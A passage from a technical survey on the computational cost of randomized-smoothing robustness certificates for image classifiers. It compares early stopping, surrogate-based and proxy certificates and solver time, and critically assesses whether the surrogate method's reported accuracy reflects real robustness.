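For most inputs, checking whether the certified radius reaches a particular value takes fewer votes than a fixed budget of 100,000. With $\alpha=0.001$, 40 unanimous votes certify a radius of $\sigma$, 301 certify $2\sigma$ and 5,114 certify $3\sigma$.

If the certifier recomputes the Clopper-Pearson bound after every vote and stops as soon as it is high enough, the probability of error can exceed $\alpha$, because each check is another chance for the bound to be wrong. Confidence sequences avoid this problem. They are intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so the certifier can stop at any time. Voráček builds them for smoothing from a betting argument. As in the standard procedure, the certificate for each input is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$.

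Lin and colleagues timed several of these methods at $\sigma=0.5$. Voráček's method took 1.2 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.8 for the standard procedure, and 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 123.5. Certified accuracy on noise-trained networks was nearly the same, at 40.9% instead of 41.4% for radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10. A method by Chen and co-authors that allocates a different number of votes to each input saved less time (6.6 seconds on CIFAR-10) and lost about two percentage points of certified accuracy.

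The samples saved by early stopping could be used to estimate an additional statistic without weakening the guarantee. The certifier would keep one confidence sequence for $p_A$ and another for $q_A$, each with failure probability $\alpha/2$. Because both hold at every sample size, it could decide after each vote which distribution to query next. Many inputs would pass on $p_A$ alone after a few hundred votes. An input needs $q_A$ when its exact standard radius is slightly too small, since more votes under $P$ cannot certify it. Early stopping saves the fewest samples on these inputs, so the samples for estimating $q_A$ have to come from those saved on easier inputs.

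### Replacing votes with a surrogate

Laplace-bridged smoothing, by Lin and colleagues, removes nearly all of the queries. It needs access to the network's internals and works as follows:

1. Run the network once on the clean input. This gives the logits $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$, which are the raw outputs for the $K$ classes before their conversion to scores. Also compute how fast the network's internal features change with the input.
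2. Treat the network as linear around the input. Gaussian noise on the input then becomes approximately Gaussian noise on the logits, with some covariance $\Sigma$. A further term in $\Sigma$ represents uncertainty about the weights of the last layer.
3. Replace the resulting distribution of class scores with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family for lists of probabilities that sum to 1. Its parameters are

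$$a_k=\frac{1}{\Sigma_{kk}}\left(1-\frac2K+\frac{e^{\mu_k}}{K^2}\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{-\mu_l}\right).$$

4. Draw 100,000 score vectors from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the top class has the highest score. Apply Clopper-Pearson to this count and insert the bound into the standard radius formula.

The Clopper-Pearson bound in the last step is valid for the top-class probability under the surrogate, but not for $p_A$, the base classifier's top-class probability under real noise. More draws narrow the interval but don't bring the surrogate's probability closer to $p_A$.

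Lin and colleagues analyze the approximation in step 3 and show that, if $\Sigma$ is small, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two score distributions is at most a constant times the size of $\Sigma$, plus smaller terms. But the certificate doesn't compute the constant or subtract the error from the radius, and the bound doesn't cover the linear approximation in step 2. At $\sigma=0.5$, a CIFAR-10 noise vector has a length of about 28, and a deep network seems unlikely to be close to linear over that distance.

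Lin and colleagues report a certified accuracy at radius 0 of 85.4% for Laplace-bridged smoothing on a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, and 8.4% for the standard procedure on networks trained without noise. A certificate at radius 0 means only that the correct class wins more than half of the votes. With 100,000 votes, the standard procedure misses such a majority only when it is extremely narrow. If both figures are for the same network, then for about 77% of the test images the surrogate predicts a majority that is absent from the real votes. The higher figure, which Lin and colleagues present as an improvement in certified robustness, more likely results from the surrogate's errors in predicting how the network behaves under noise.

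The time savings are 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, certification with a smaller network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691. The saved time can't be used directly to add a statistic to a sound certificate, because a surrogate estimate of $q_A$ would have the same uncontrolled error. But a surrogate could safely be used for choices that don't affect validity, such as where to set the cutoff $T$ or how to split the budget, as long as the bounds then come from real votes.

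### Guarantees that hold on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues keep a statistical guarantee but change what it covers. Their proxy certificate approves or rejects an input with a test that takes little compute, such as whether the network's highest score exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. They tune $\lambda$ on unlabeled clean inputs from the same source as future inputs, using conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from coverage to other error rates. In the main version, they run a computationally heavy sound certificate only on this calibration set, so testing a new input takes one query.

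A false approval occurs when an attack has changed the prediction and the proxy still approves the input. For attacks up to the chosen radius, the probability of this is at most $\alpha$, averaged over the calibration set, the clean inputs and the noise. Smoothing extends the guarantee from clean to attacked inputs. In the version with one noisy copy per calibration input, an attack of length 0.14 at $\sigma=0.5$ can raise an error rate of 2.7% to at most 5%. To guarantee a rate of at most 5%, the certifier therefore calibrates for 2.7%, which takes at least 36 calibration inputs.

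Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't hold for any particular input, class or subpopulation, and that the error rate for a given calibration set can exceed $\alpha$. The error rate is the number of false approvals divided by the total number of inputs, including those the proxy rejects. On ImageNet, the proxy approved 56.1% of inputs at $\alpha=5\%$, so up to 8.9% of those approvals can be false under the guarantee. In the standard certificate, $\alpha$ limits only the effect of sampling error, and does so for each input.

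The comparison with smoothing at radius 0.14 and $\sigma=0.5$ was as follows:

| Method | Guarantee | Inputs certified | Queries to certify | Queries including the choice of class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | each input | 70.1% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | on average | 56.1% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if it rejects | on average | 72.4% | 779 | 829 |

Saving queries requires giving up less than the table suggests. The radius is only $0.28\sigma$, which 14 unanimous votes are enough to certify at $\alpha=0.001$. Smoothing with early stopping would therefore certify many of these images with a few dozen votes and keep the guarantee for each input. The proxy has a clearer advantage when even a few dozen queries are too many.

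A proxy could also reduce the computation that additional statistics require. Double-sampling certificates could be computed once for the few hundred inputs in the calibration set, rather than for every new input. The combined method could use the second noise distribution only for inputs that the proxy rejects. In both cases the final guarantee would hold only on average, so the larger radius from $q_A$ would no longer be guaranteed for each individual input.

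### Time to solve the dual problem

Computing the certificate also takes time, but no queries. This time is negligible for the two-class radius and the score CDF, which need only a few evaluations of $\Phi$ or its inverse. Li and colleagues took an average of 10.5 seconds per image to find the radius for double sampling at $\sigma=0.5$ on MNIST, 4.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on ImageNet. The time doesn't depend on the network or the number of votes, and it grows only logarithmically with the input dimension.

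The solver's 3.2 seconds add less than 2% to the roughly 200 seconds that sampling takes for an ImageNet image. The proportion is larger on CIFAR-10, where sampling is faster. Based on the times Lin and colleagues measured, the solver would add almost half to the 9.8 seconds of the standard procedure and would take nearly four times as long as the 1.2 seconds with early stopping. These ratios are rough because the measurements come from different hardware. Still, if a certifier saves queries so that it can estimate $q_A$, the solver may take longer than the sampling.

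When the solver has to use random sampling, as it does for non-Euclidean perturbations, Li and colleagues draw 50,000 noise vectors once and reuse them throughout the search instead of drawing new ones at every step. They store only three densities for each vector, so memory use doesn't grow with the dimension. They then check the resulting multipliers on a second set of vectors. If the check fails, which they say seldom happens, they use the standard certificate.

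The solver's answer depends on the image only through the confidence bounds and the choice of $Q$. Li and colleagues plan to reuse results between images with similar intervals. This would be simple with the bounds on short and long noise, because the guarantee never falls as either share rises. A certifier could solve the problem once for a grid of values of $u$ and $v$, round each image's bounds down to the nearest grid point, and look up a valid radius.
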